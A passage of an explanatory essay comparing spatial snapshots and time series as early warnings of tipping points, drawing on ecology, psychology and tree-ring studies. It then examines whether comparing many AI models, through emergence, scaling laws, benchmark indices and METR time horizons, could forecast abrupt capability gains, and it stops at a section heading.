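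V(Δ) reflects differences in how far the units' equilibria have moved, as well as slow recovery. These differences alone raise V(Δ) in the example, where the three units have no random fluctuations. This can be useful information near a fold, where equilibria move faster and faster. But V(Δ) would also rise and steepen without a tipping point if each unit declined in proportion to the stress, some more steeply than others. Doubling the stress would then double the differences between the declines and quadruple V(Δ).

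Every simulation Bandara and colleagues analysed contained a tipping event, so the results do not show how often harmless changes would set off a false alarm. The movement of equilibria may also explain why a single snapshot gave better warning than 200 readings, even though the variance of those readings has a random error of only about 10 percent. The temporal variance measured only fluctuations around one unit's equilibrium, while V(Δ) also measured how far the units' equilibria had moved apart.

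### Changes that cancel in the average

In Clarke and colleagues' ring, the deviation that fades most slowly raises or lowers all points together, so the average is the best quantity to follow over time. Other systems become unstable in an uneven pattern that an average can miss. Robinson and Donovan (2025), in *Assessing and comparing early warning signal performance in spatially-structured systems*, studied such a case in two models of asthmatic lungs. During an asthma attack, some airways constrict in clusters while others stay open. In both models, the variance and autocorrelation of the average airway width fell as the tipping point approached for most window lengths, although the researchers had expected a rise based on theory.

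Robinson and Donovan also simulated a harvested population and analysed a map of the Serengeti, which changes from grassland to woodland along a rainfall gradient. They scored each signal with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the signal rises at every step towards the transition, −1 if it falls at every step, and near 0 if it has no trend. The two airway models describe the same lungs, one as a grid of separate airways and the other as an approximation of continuous tissue.

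| Signal | Airways, grid model | Airways, continuous model | Harvested population | Serengeti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial correlation | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Spatial variance | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Spatial skewness | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.14 |

Spatial correlation ranks above variance in every column, and skewness shows no useful trend. In the Serengeti, only the trend in correlation was statistically significant. In the yeast results, by contrast, variation between patches rose measurably but correlation did not. The amount of data may explain much of this difference, since even the smaller simulated grids had 800 pairs of neighbours, compared with 36 on the yeast plate. Kendall's τ also measures only how consistently a signal rises, so a signal that rises by a tiny amount at every step still scores 1.

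In the continuous airway model, the best signals came from combining space and time. Robinson and Donovan measured how the grid cells varied together within a time window, then found the combination of cells that fluctuated most. The variance of this combination rose strongly as the transition approached. This method can detect an uneven pattern that the average misses, but it requires repeated surveys of the same places.

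The paper's abstract says that spatial signals generally performed better, while its discussion concludes that neither kind typically outperforms the other. The results support the more cautious conclusion. Spatial signals clearly performed better in the continuous airway model, but neither kind did better overall in the grid model of the same lungs. In the harvested population, most signals of both kinds worked.

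*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviews empirical case studies selected from 887 publications, found by searching the literature from 2004 to April 2023. In most of these cases, most of the warning signals performed positively. This result combines spatial and temporal signals, so it does not show which are better. It may also be too favourable, because researchers are more likely to publish a signal that worked, and a study of a known collapse cannot show how often the same signal appears when no collapse follows.

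### Choosing between a snapshot and a record

The table assumes that the collapse is one that slow recovery precedes.

| Condition | Better data | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fast change, weak coupling | Spatial | A snapshot needs no window, so it reflects current conditions |
| Slow change, strong coupling | Time series of the average | Coupling evens out differences between units but leaves the slow average unchanged |
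| Fast change, strong coupling | Neither | The record is too short and the units differ too little |
| Many isolated units under the same conditions | Spatial | Each unit adds an independent reading, even when recovery is slow |
| Few units, slow change | Time series | Ten units leave a 47 percent error in the variance, while a record can grow longer |
| Large lasting differences, no earlier data | Time series | One unit's record does not contain the differences between units |
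| Large lasting differences, early baselines available | Spatial, on simulated evidence | Subtracting baselines removes the original differences |
| Instability in an uneven pattern | Spatial, ideally repeated over time | High and low places cancel in the average |
| A lasting bad patch beside healthy ones | Spatial, using recovery length | The loss spreads farther as recovery slows |

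## When many units can stand in for one unit over time

A snapshot of many patches can replace a long record of one patch only if the patches differ from one another in the way that a single patch differs from itself over time. The argument for the replacement has four premises:

1. The units are replicates, so they differ only by chance.
2. Their chance deviations are largely independent, or the observer knows how the units are coupled.
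3. Each unit has settled under its present condition.
4. The observer can put units at different distances from the tipping point in order without using the outcome.

If all four conditions hold, the variation across units at one moment estimates how much one unit varies over time, and comparing groups of units shows how that variation increases closer to the tipping point.

### Ergodicity

A process is ergodic if a statistic calculated across many units at one moment has the same expected value as the statistic calculated from a long record of any one unit. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives two conditions for ergodicity. The process must be stationary, meaning its mean, variance and other statistical properties do not change over time, and homogeneous, meaning every unit has the same properties.

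Tossing 1,000 fair coins once each gives about half heads, and so does tossing one fair coin 1,000 times. If half of the coins instead land heads 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time, tossing them all once still gives about half heads, but no single coin would land heads about half the time over many tosses.

Dai, Korolev and Gore relied on ergodicity when they took the variation between yeast patches on one day as a sign of how strongly each patch fluctuates over time. They had good reason to do so because the cultures shared one strain, medium, plate and dilution factor, and they had removed the density gradient across the plate.

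### Two substitutions

Comparing many units can replace repeated sampling of one unit at a fixed condition. For example, 46 cultures at a dilution factor of 1,000 can stand in for a long record of one such culture. The comparison can also replace following one unit as its conditions change, as when cultures kept at dilution factors of 500, 1,000 and 1,400 stand in for a single culture whose conditions get worse. Ecologists call this replacement of a history with a set of places "space-for-time substitution."

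For most spatial warning signals, measurements across many locations need to replace only repeated sampling within each environmental condition. As Bandara and colleagues describe these signals, the observer takes one snapshot in each condition, and the same system still passes through all the conditions. An observer who has only one snapshot, and compares healthy-looking regions with worse ones, is also using differences between locations to replace the change in a single system over time.

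Comparing many units at one time can give a wrong picture of how one unit changes over time, even when all units respond identically to a change. Hamaker and Schuurman give an invented example in which a drink makes every person less anxious by the same amount, but people who are more anxious on average also drink more. A survey on one evening would therefore show that drinkers are more anxious, and someone who used it to infer the effect of a drink on a person would get the direction wrong.

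The yeast experimenters made both replacements, but they also checked the passage directly, in the run where conditions worsened over time.

### Replicates and independence

In the daily model of isolated patches, the variance is s²/(1 − Λ²), so an observer who knows the noise variance s² can calculate the return factor Λ from the measured variance. The estimate can be badly wrong if the patches are not replicates.

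Suppose half the patches have a return factor of 0.5 and half 0.9, with the same average density. The snapshot variance is about 3.30 s², midway between the two groups' variances of 1.33 s² and 5.26 s². An observer who treats the patches as replicates will calculate a return factor of 0.83 and a recovery time of 5.5 days, although the true recovery times are 1.4 and 9.5 days. If only one patch in ten is slow, the calculated recovery time is 2.3 days, so the result barely reflects the endangered patch.

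Lasting differences in density distort the autocorrelation too. An observer with two snapshots, taken a day apart, might correlate the first day's densities with the second day's across all patches. If S is the variance of the lasting differences and V the variance of the fluctuations, the expected correlation is

(S + ΛV)/(S + V)

With Λ = 0.5, this gives 0.75 when S equals V and 0.88 when S is three times V. The patches seem to recover slowly because their lasting differences do not fade. Subtracting each patch's earlier baseline would remove this error.

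Unknown coupling usually leads to the opposite mistake. The row of ten patches with a return factor of 0.9 and a dispersal rate of 0.5 had a spatial variance of only 1.81 s². An observer who assumed the patches were isolated would calculate a return factor of 0.67 and a recovery time of 2.5 days, about a quarter of the true value. Knowing the dispersal rate would let the observer correct for the coupling. Coupling that changes between surveys is a worse problem. If a barrier cut all the links in this row, the variance would rise to 5.26 s² even though each patch would recover as quickly as before, and a healthy row would produce a false alarm in the same way.

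### Settling

Patches that start out alike need time to drift apart. If all patches have the same density on day 0 and independent noise acts on them afterwards, their variance on day t is

s²·(1 − Λ^(2t))/(1 − Λ²)

| Days since the patches were alike | Variance, Λ = 0.5 | Variance, Λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 s² | 1.00 s² |
| 2 | 1.25 s² | 1.81 s² |
| 5 | 1.33 s² | 3.43 s² |
| 15 | 1.33 s² | 5.04 s² |
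| Settled | 1.33 s² | 5.26 s² |

On the first day, the snapshot contains no information about recovery. By the fifth day, the slow patches have about 2.6 times the variance of the quick ones, compared with 3.9 times once both have settled. The variance takes about 2 days to reach 95 percent of its settled value at Λ = 0.5, 14 days at 0.9 and 149 days at 0.99. An experimenter who gives every group the same short time to settle will therefore underestimate the signal most in the group closest to collapse.

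Units can also settle around different equilibria. At a dilution factor where yeast can either survive or go extinct, nine cultures might survive at a density of 100 while one goes extinct and stays at 0. The standard deviation across the ten would be 32, even if none of them fluctuated over time. All ten follow the same rules under the same conditions, so following the same rules is not enough for ergodicity. An observer has to check that the units have settled around the same equilibrium, which here means leaving out the extinct culture.

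### Putting the units in order

The yeast experimenters knew from the dilution factors which cultures were closest to the fold. In other studies, an observer may be tempted to sort the units by what later happened to them.

Suppose many populations are equally far from a tipping point, each with a return factor of 0.5, and a few happen to drop to 80 below their normal density and die out. In the daily model with normally distributed noise, a record has the same statistics read backwards as forwards, so those populations were on average 40 below normal one day earlier, 20 below two days earlier and 10 below three days earlier. An observer who labels them "close to the tipping point" after the event will find a steady decline before the collapse that the survivors lack, even though the populations were identical and the ones that died out did so by chance.

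Sorting units by a quantity that is part of the signal causes a similar error. Three regions might have average densities of 100, 80 and 60 because their soils differ, each with a standard deviation of 10. If an observer treats lower density as closeness to collapse, the coefficient of variation appears to rise from 10 to 12.5 to 16.7 percent as collapse approaches, even though all three regions recover equally fast. Sorting by a measure of stress that does not depend on the population, such as harvest rate or salt concentration, avoids both problems, provided the tipping point lies at the same stress level for every unit.

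### Variation between people and within people

Psychologists have tested more directly than ecologists whether comparing many units can replace sampling one unit repeatedly. Much of their research compares many people on one occasion, then uses the result to describe processes within a person. Peter Molenaar brought ergodicity into this debate in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004). According to Hamaker and Schuurman, he argued that psychological processes are extremely unlikely to meet the conditions for ergodicity, and that psychologists therefore also need to study single individuals through time series.

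Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, measured the mismatch in six existing datasets. In the first, 78 people, some healthy and some with anxiety or depression, rated their moods by phone four times a day for about a month. Fisher and colleagues calculated the correlation between two moods over time within each of the 78 people, then across all the people on each of 78 occasions. The table gives average correlations for six of their nine comparisons.

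| Pair of measures | Within people | Across people |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Positive and negative feelings, personality disorders | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Positive and negative feelings, depression | −0.33 | −0.26 |
| Positive and negative feelings, mindfulness trial | −0.58 | −0.50 |

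Agreement is poor in the upper three rows and fairly good in the lower three. Lasting differences between people can explain the poor agreement. If such differences accounted for 60 percent of the variance in both depressed mood and worry, and people's long-run averages correlated at 0.92, then with a within-person correlation of 0.40 the correlation across people would be 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 0.71. People who are often depressed also worry a lot in general, but that is little evidence of whether a given person worries more on a bad day.

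Even where the averages agree, they may describe few individuals. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. After Fisher and colleagues removed the dependence between successive answers, the individual correlations still had a standard deviation of 0.21. With about 130 answers per person, chance alone would produce one of about 0.08, so most of the spread reflects real differences between people.

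Two of the paper's other comparisons are weaker than they look. Average scores within and across people agreed for 14 of 15 variables, but both averages come from nearly the same grid of numbers, so they could hardly have differed much. Scores were also 4 to 13 times as spread out within individuals as across groups, but the group figures appear to be the spread of averages over whole cross-sections. Averaging over 83 people would by itself make the spread about 9 times smaller than that of single values, and the reported ratios in the dataset with 83 people were 9.1 and 9.3.

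The correlations are still good evidence that a cross-section of people can mislead. How far this applies to other units depends on how much those units differ from one another. People differ in temperament and history, while yeast cultures from one strain are almost identical, so the psychological results are closer to a worst case than to a typical one.

### Trees across places and across years

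Tree rings allow a direct test of whether comparing trees in different conditions can replace following one tree as conditions change, because each tree's rings record its past growth. Perret, Evans and Sax (2023), in *A species' response to spatial climatic variation does not predict its response*, collected 339 growth series of ponderosa pine from 23 sites in the western United States. The climate there was fairly stable for much of the twentieth century and began to warm steadily in the early 1980s. The researchers fitted a model to growth from 1900 to 1982, then used it to predict growth from 1982 to 2015.

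The model separately estimated how tree growth responded to differences in average climate between sites and to differences in climate between years at the same site. Trees grew faster at warmer sites but slower in warmer years. The comparison between sites therefore predicted that warming would speed up growth, while the comparison between years predicted that it would slow growth down.

Actual growth matched the predictions based on comparing years much more closely than those based on comparing sites. The site-based predictions were less accurate the more a site had warmed, and above about 0.5 °C of warming they correlated negatively with actual growth. Under the strongest warming scenario, the site-based projections for 2100 showed growth increases of up to 300 percent, while the year-based projections showed declines in most populations.

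The comparison slightly favored the prediction from years. Perret and colleagues used 30-year average climates for the prediction from sites, so it could not follow individual good and bad years, and this alone would lower its correlation with annual growth. But it does not explain why the predicted trend had the wrong direction. The prediction from years also has limits. It assumes that trees will respond to a degree of warming in future as they did before 1982, which Perret and colleagues think may make it too optimistic.

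The mismatch has two likely causes. The sites are not replicates, because soil, competition and the trees' genes differ between them. The sites and the warming forests are also at different stages of adjustment. Evans points out in *Scientists may be using a flawed strategy to predict* (2023) that spatial patterns are an end point, reached after species have had a long time to evolve, disperse and sort themselves across the landscape. A forest that has warmed for 30 years has not had that time. Comparing sites might still show where forests end up after many generations of trees, even if it doesn't show how existing trees will fare this century.

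Psychologists give much the same explanation for why differences between people are structured differently from changes within a person. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures of cognitive abilities* reports on people who did a set of cognitive tasks daily for about half a year. It attributes the differences between people to their long, cumulative history with many kinds of task, and describes the changes within a person as reflecting short-term processes more directly.

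Substituting sites for years worked better for rainfall. Pines grew faster at wetter sites and in wetter years, but the difference was smaller between years. Using the sites to predict the effect of a drier climate would therefore give the right direction but overestimate the size.

Perret and colleagues cite similar contrasts between space and time in other trees, bunchgrasses, regional bird populations and an alpine plant. These are examples of failure, with no count of successes, so they do not show how often the substitution fails. The pine study also concerns average growth far from any known tipping point. It tests whether places can stand in for later times, but not whether variance or autocorrelation would transfer better than the average did.

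### When a cross-section is enough

Most questions don't require full ergodicity. In *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, a reply to Fisher and colleagues, Adolf and Fried argue that an inference from group to individual can also hold if the analyst controls for differences between individuals and for changes over time. How many differences the analyst must control for, and whether the conclusion is still meaningful afterwards, depends on the case.

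Random assignment is one way to get this by design. Patients in a drug trial differ in many ways, but chance spreads those differences evenly over the treated and untreated groups. The difference in outcomes between the groups then estimates the drug's average effect within a person, as long as conditions stay stable over time. That average may not match the effect on any individual patient. For example, a drug that improves half the patients by 10 points and harms the other half by 4 has an average effect of 3.

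For warning signals, random assignment helps more with comparing conditions than with replacing repeated samples of one culture. If an experimenter randomly assigns unequal cultures to dilution factors, each group starts with about the same lasting differences among its cultures, so a higher variance at a higher dilution factor must come from the dilution. But the dilution may have widened those differences rather than slowed recovery. The lasting differences also make the variance within any one group too large to be an estimate of how much a single culture fluctuates.

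Fisher and colleagues suggest that researchers who collect cross-sections also follow a subsample over time and compare the two. A short follow-up can be enough when recovery is quick. At a return factor of 0.5, 20 daily readings count as about 12 independent ones, so following ten isolated patches for 20 days gives an estimate of the within-patch variance that is accurate to about 13 percent. If the variance across patches is much larger, the patches are not replicates. At a return factor of 0.9, the same 20 days count as only about two independent readings per patch. An observer should therefore make this check while the system is still far from its tipping point, and repeat it if the units may have diverged since.

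## Comparing many AI models at one moment

The developer of a large language model, a program that learns from text to answer questions and write code, may want to know whether the next version will suddenly be able to plan an attack on a computer network. The developer has no long record of one model to use as a warning, because a released model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same, and the next version is a different model. But hundreds of models exist at any moment. If they could serve the same purpose as the yeast patches, comparing them might show that an abrupt gain in a dangerous capability is near.

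Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that if a capability can appear after a small increase in model size or training time, tests on smaller or unfinished models give little assurance about the final model.

### Tipping points and steep curves

Researchers need to show that abrupt gains in performance are the kind of change that slow recovery precedes before they look for slow recovery among models. Near a fold, the same conditions allow two outcomes, and recovery slows. On a steep but smooth curve, each amount of training gives only one level of performance, and the rise involves no recovery that could slow down.

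A slow period before a jump is not enough to show critical slowing down either. Barez and colleagues describe theoretical work in which training passes close to a series of saddle points, where progress almost stops until the model starts moving in a direction that leads away. Suppose a skill starts at a strength of 0.001 and grows in proportion to its strength until it reaches 1. Halfway through that time, its strength is only about 0.03, so a test would show a long plateau and then a leap. This plateau is not critical slowing down, because a small push towards the skill grows, whereas near a fold a small push fades, only more slowly than before.

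### The dispute over abrupt gains

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By that definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the answers. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and each is independently correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct with probability p¹⁰.

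| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of wrong tokens in ten | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 questions, the weakest of these models would usually score zero and so seem to lack the ability.

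Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92 percent of the claimed cases appeared under two metrics, one that gives credit only for an exact match and another only if the model's top choice is the right option.

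This is a good explanation of the jumps that researchers saw in a handful of models with all-or-nothing scores, but such jumps could still be harmful. A ten-step attack on a network succeeds only if every step works, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. In that case, the gain would be abrupt in practice but still predictable from the success rate of single steps, without a tipping point.

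Later work has found jumps that a change of metric does not remove. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics reduce irregular scaling without eliminating it. According to Barez and colleagues, sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the error on single examples and in models' internal structure during training. One example is the formation of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. In one set of models, they formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The models' use of earlier text improved sharply in the same period, but their overall error showed only a small bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output changed abruptly together.

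But studies of models' internals have also found gradual changes behind sudden jumps in performance. In small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the mechanism behind the correct answers grows gradually during a long plateau, and only the test score jumps. In other controlled experiments, many components improve gradually and their sum changes sharply. Barez and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Physicists usually have an agreed quantity that marks a new phase. *Emergence* (2025) notes that AI researchers are still struggling to agree on metrics that show clear discontinuities.

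So some abrupt gains are probably real, but that is far from enough to show a fold. The most suggestive evidence for two stable states comes from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey which notes that training runs differing only in their random starting point can split into two groups. Nobody in this dispute has measured how fast a model recovers from a small disturbance as it nears a jump, and every warning signal in the yeast depends on that recovery rate.

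### Nobody seems to have tried it

No published study appears to have used spatial variance, spatial correlation or recovery length across a set of AI models to warn of an abrupt gain, although one may exist.

The most closely related work is *Entropy Collapse* (2025), a preprint on how intelligent systems lose their diversity. It claims to prove that for one class of models this loss is a first-order (discontinuous) transition, and that critical slowing down therefore cannot warn of it. This does not hold for all discontinuous transitions, since yeast populations collapse abruptly and do slow down first. The claim fits better with a system that jumps well before its fold, when recovery has hardly slowed, as a harvested landscape can beyond its Maxwell point. The preprint also concerns a loss of diversity rather than a gain in capability.

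Other researchers look for precursors inside models. Barez and colleagues report that nearly all of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers study the finished mechanism, work out what to measure, and then check saved versions of the same model. This can show that a precursor existed, but the researchers already know where the jump is, and a forecaster would not.

### Forecasting one model's level from others

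Comparing models does make it possible to forecast how well a stronger model will perform. The usual tool is a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates performance to a model's size, training data or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train it). Fitting one normally requires several models from a single family, such as the small, medium and large versions of Meta's Llama 2, and most families have only three to five models.

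Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to pool families. They assume that every model has a capability S, which predicts its accuracy on a task, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute C into capability:

ln[accuracy/(1 − accuracy)] = β·S + α

S = θ·ln C + ν

β and α depend on the task and are the same for all models, while θ and ν depend on the model family. In the full method, S has three components, which Ruan and colleagues extracted from the scores of 77 models in 21 families on standard benchmarks (sets of test questions with known answers). One component accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and all three accounted for about 97 percent. Placing a model on the curve doesn't require knowing its compute, so the method also works for models whose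 developers keep that figure secret.

A simplified case with one component shows why this can forecast a jump. Let β = 2 and α = −6. Three weak models with S of 1, 1.5 and 2 score 1.8, 4.7 and 11.9 percent. On the left-hand scale of the first equation, these scores are −4, −3 and −2, which fall on a straight line when plotted against S. Extending the line to S = 4 gives +2, or 88 percent. The three low scores are therefore enough to predict the rise from 12 to 88 percent, which would look abrupt from the raw scores alone.

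The forecasts did well on models that had been set aside. The researchers fitted their laws to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, which they checked against 20 new models that September. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, forecasts from capability were much more accurate than forecasts from training compute. For two arithmetic tasks, the researchers fitted only very weak models, because the training set would otherwise have contained too many near-perfect scores. They also predicted GPT-4's performance on multi-step tasks, but that test held out few models, only the top 10 percent on each benchmark.

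The method still needs the weak models to get some questions right. On 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 1.8 percent gets about two right and could easily get none. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) offers a possible way around this problem. It gives models hints of graded strength, fits one surface to all the scores, and uses that surface to estimate scores without hints. When the surface was fitted only to smaller models, its average forecast for the largest model beat the baseline in 17 of 19 comparisons.

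Forecasts of this kind are not reliable for every task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that predicted performance from pretraining loss, a model's error in predicting text. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. In the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, or showed too much noise or no trend. The set-up also mattered, since a test of common-sense questions gave a smooth trend in one study and an irregular one in another. This result concerns laws based on loss, so it doesn't refute Ruan and colleagues, but it suggests that predictable results on four tasks are weak grounds for trusting a forecast about a fifth.

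None of these methods uses fluctuations. In the example above, the three scores would give a prediction of 88 percent even if no model had ever deviated from its expected performance. This is an advantage where the curve is smooth, but if there were a tipping point between the weak and strong models, the straight line would miss it and give no warning.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes a similar approach over a longer period. A benchmark soon becomes too easy to separate the best models, so a long record needs many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. For model m and benchmark b,

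score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(b)·[C(m) − D(b)]))

Here C(m) is the model's capability, D(b) is the benchmark's difficulty and α(b) is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The fit estimates all these numbers together, without using dates or compute. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this method with different units, and according to *Frontier Lag* (2026) it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

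On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 5, they would score 8 and 94 percent. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so steady progress from GPT-4's capability to GPT-5's would take just under two years. Despite that steady progress, scores on this benchmark would barely change at first, then rise sharply, then level off.

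The index has been better for describing trends than for predicting changes in them. A forecast from September 2024, a date Ho and colleagues chose as a hard case, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress, probably because developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. The researchers also built a detector for sudden accelerations. In simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate of progress two to three months after it began, if all models sped up. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38 percent of the time on average. On the real data, it put a break in April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is the closest that a comparison of models has come to an alarm, and even a perfect version would detect a change only after it had started.

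### METR's series is a chain of models

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided, publishes data that look more like a time series. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for an early GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5.

Every point on that chart is a different model, often from a different company. The series is like the records of an ecologist who visits a new patch each spring, always choosing the densest one known. Such records can show how the highest density changes, but they contain no repeated readings of one population, so an analyst can't measure its return to equilibrium. An analyst could still calculate the lag-1 autocorrelation of the deviations from the trend line. But successive models from one company share methods and data, and that alone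 would tend to put them on the same side of the line.

The trend itself depends on where it starts and on the tasks. METR's January update, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Older tasks | Newer tasks | Growth in one year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
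| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The newer figure for 2019 uses the old estimates for the three earliest models, which METR did not retest. Changing the tasks lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which steepened the recent trend even though neither model had changed.

Newer measurements do not make the series easier to interpret. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a March 2026 correction to an error that had affected its measurements, and the 89-day figure predates it. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. METR also cautions that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

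### Models are not replicates

Models do badly on all four conditions for replacing a long record with a snapshot: replication, independence, settling and a known order.

AI models have lasting differences in design, data and size. Some families get far more capability from the same compute than others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites work showing large differences even among models with similar compute, because training after the main phase brings out abilities to varying degrees. It therefore estimates the best performance attainable at each level of compute rather than the average, which would hide much of this variation. In Masuda's terms, nearly all the variance across models comes from lasting differences rather than fluctuations.

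Lasting differences between models can also produce a false signal. An example is two models 0.2 capability units apart, about the spread of the top ten models in Ho and colleagues' data, tested on the invented benchmark with difficulty 2.1 and slope 5.

| Capabilities of the two models | Scores | Variance of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.6 | 2.9% and 7.6% | 11 |
| 1.7 and 1.9 | 11.9% and 26.9% | 112 |
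| 2.0 and 2.2 | 37.8% and 62.2% | 300 |

As the two models improve, the variance of their scores rises more than 25-fold, although the difference in their capability stays the same. An observer who knew the yeast results would take this for a standard warning of a tipping point. The variance rises because the curve relating capability to score is S-shaped and steepest in the middle. Calculating the variance on the capability scale would remove this effect, provided the fitted curve is right.

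### Shared ancestors and shared errors

Models do not vary independently either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on Hugging Face's leaderboard (a public ranking by test score) and 71 models on another leaderboard, Helm. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard and 60 percent of the time on Helm. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong options, they would have matched about 13 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

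Some of this agreement must come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option will attract unrelated models, as it does unrelated students. Shared origins also add to it. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for two built on the same architecture, after allowing for other differences. On Helm, two Llama models, one of which the researchers describe as based on the other, gave the same wrong answer to 97 percent of the questions both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99 percent, although no connection between them has been publicly stated.

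Similarity between related models quickly reduces the effective sample size. Suppose 100 models fall into ten families of ten, with a correlation of 0.8 between the deviations of any two models in the same family and none between families. By the formula for the effective number of units, the 100 models give about as much information on variance as 15 independent ones.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies and have different architectures. As a warning signal, spatial correlation is supposed to detect rising similarity between units, but among AI models this rise seems to accompany ordinary improvement. Yearly measurements could therefore show the signal rising throughout a period of smooth progress.

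### Settling and order

Yeast patches have an equilibrium density to return to, but a released model has no such equilibrium because its parameters no longer change. Repeating a test gives slightly different scores because the model's answers are sampled. This variation is naturally largest when the model is right about half the time, and it doesn't measure how quickly anything recovers.

The order of the models is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, although their estimates for different families range from no fall to fiftyfold. At sixfold a year, a model could match one from two years earlier with a thirty-sixth of the compute, so sorting by compute alone would put old and new models in the wrong order. Sorting by release date doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 after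 o1, yet its estimated capability is lower (2.09 against 2.28).

Sorting by the capability index works better, but it has two weaknesses. If the warning signal is calculated from the same benchmark scores as the index, the order and the signal are not independent, just as sorting regions by density distorts their coefficient of variation. Models with the same index may also differ in how close they are to gaining a particular ability. Several Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. For a danger such as hacking, the coding score might matter much more than the index.

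### Does fast change favour the snapshot?

In Clarke and colleagues' simulations, spatial signals still worked when change was too fast for time series to work. AI models change fast, and no single one leaves a long record, so this looks like a reason to prefer comparing many models at one moment, despite the method's faults.

But their result depended on weak coupling and on ten points that obeyed the same equation under the same stress. Models on a leaderboard meet neither condition. Shared ancestry affects a snapshot much as coupling does, because whatever all the models share drops out when the observer subtracts the mean, although a change in one finished model does not spread to its relatives. Speed in those simulations is also relative to recovery time, and at the highest speeds no signal had any predictive skill. Without a measured recovery time for a model approaching a jump, nobody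 can tell whether AI progress falls in the fast range where snapshots help or the even faster range where no signal does.

The reply is stronger when a developer trains many copies of a model from one recipe, because those copies would share their design, data and compute, as the yeast cultures shared their medium and dilution factor.

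## Repeated training runs and neighbouring tasks

Two training runs with the same recipe still produce different models, because the program starts from random parameters and reads its training text in random order. A number called the random seed determines both. Runs that differ only in their seeds are nearly replicates. They don't influence one another, and the developer knows their size in advance. Settling is the most doubtful of the four conditions for replacing a record with a snapshot, because training usually stops on schedule whether or not the model is still changing.

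### How far repeated runs differ

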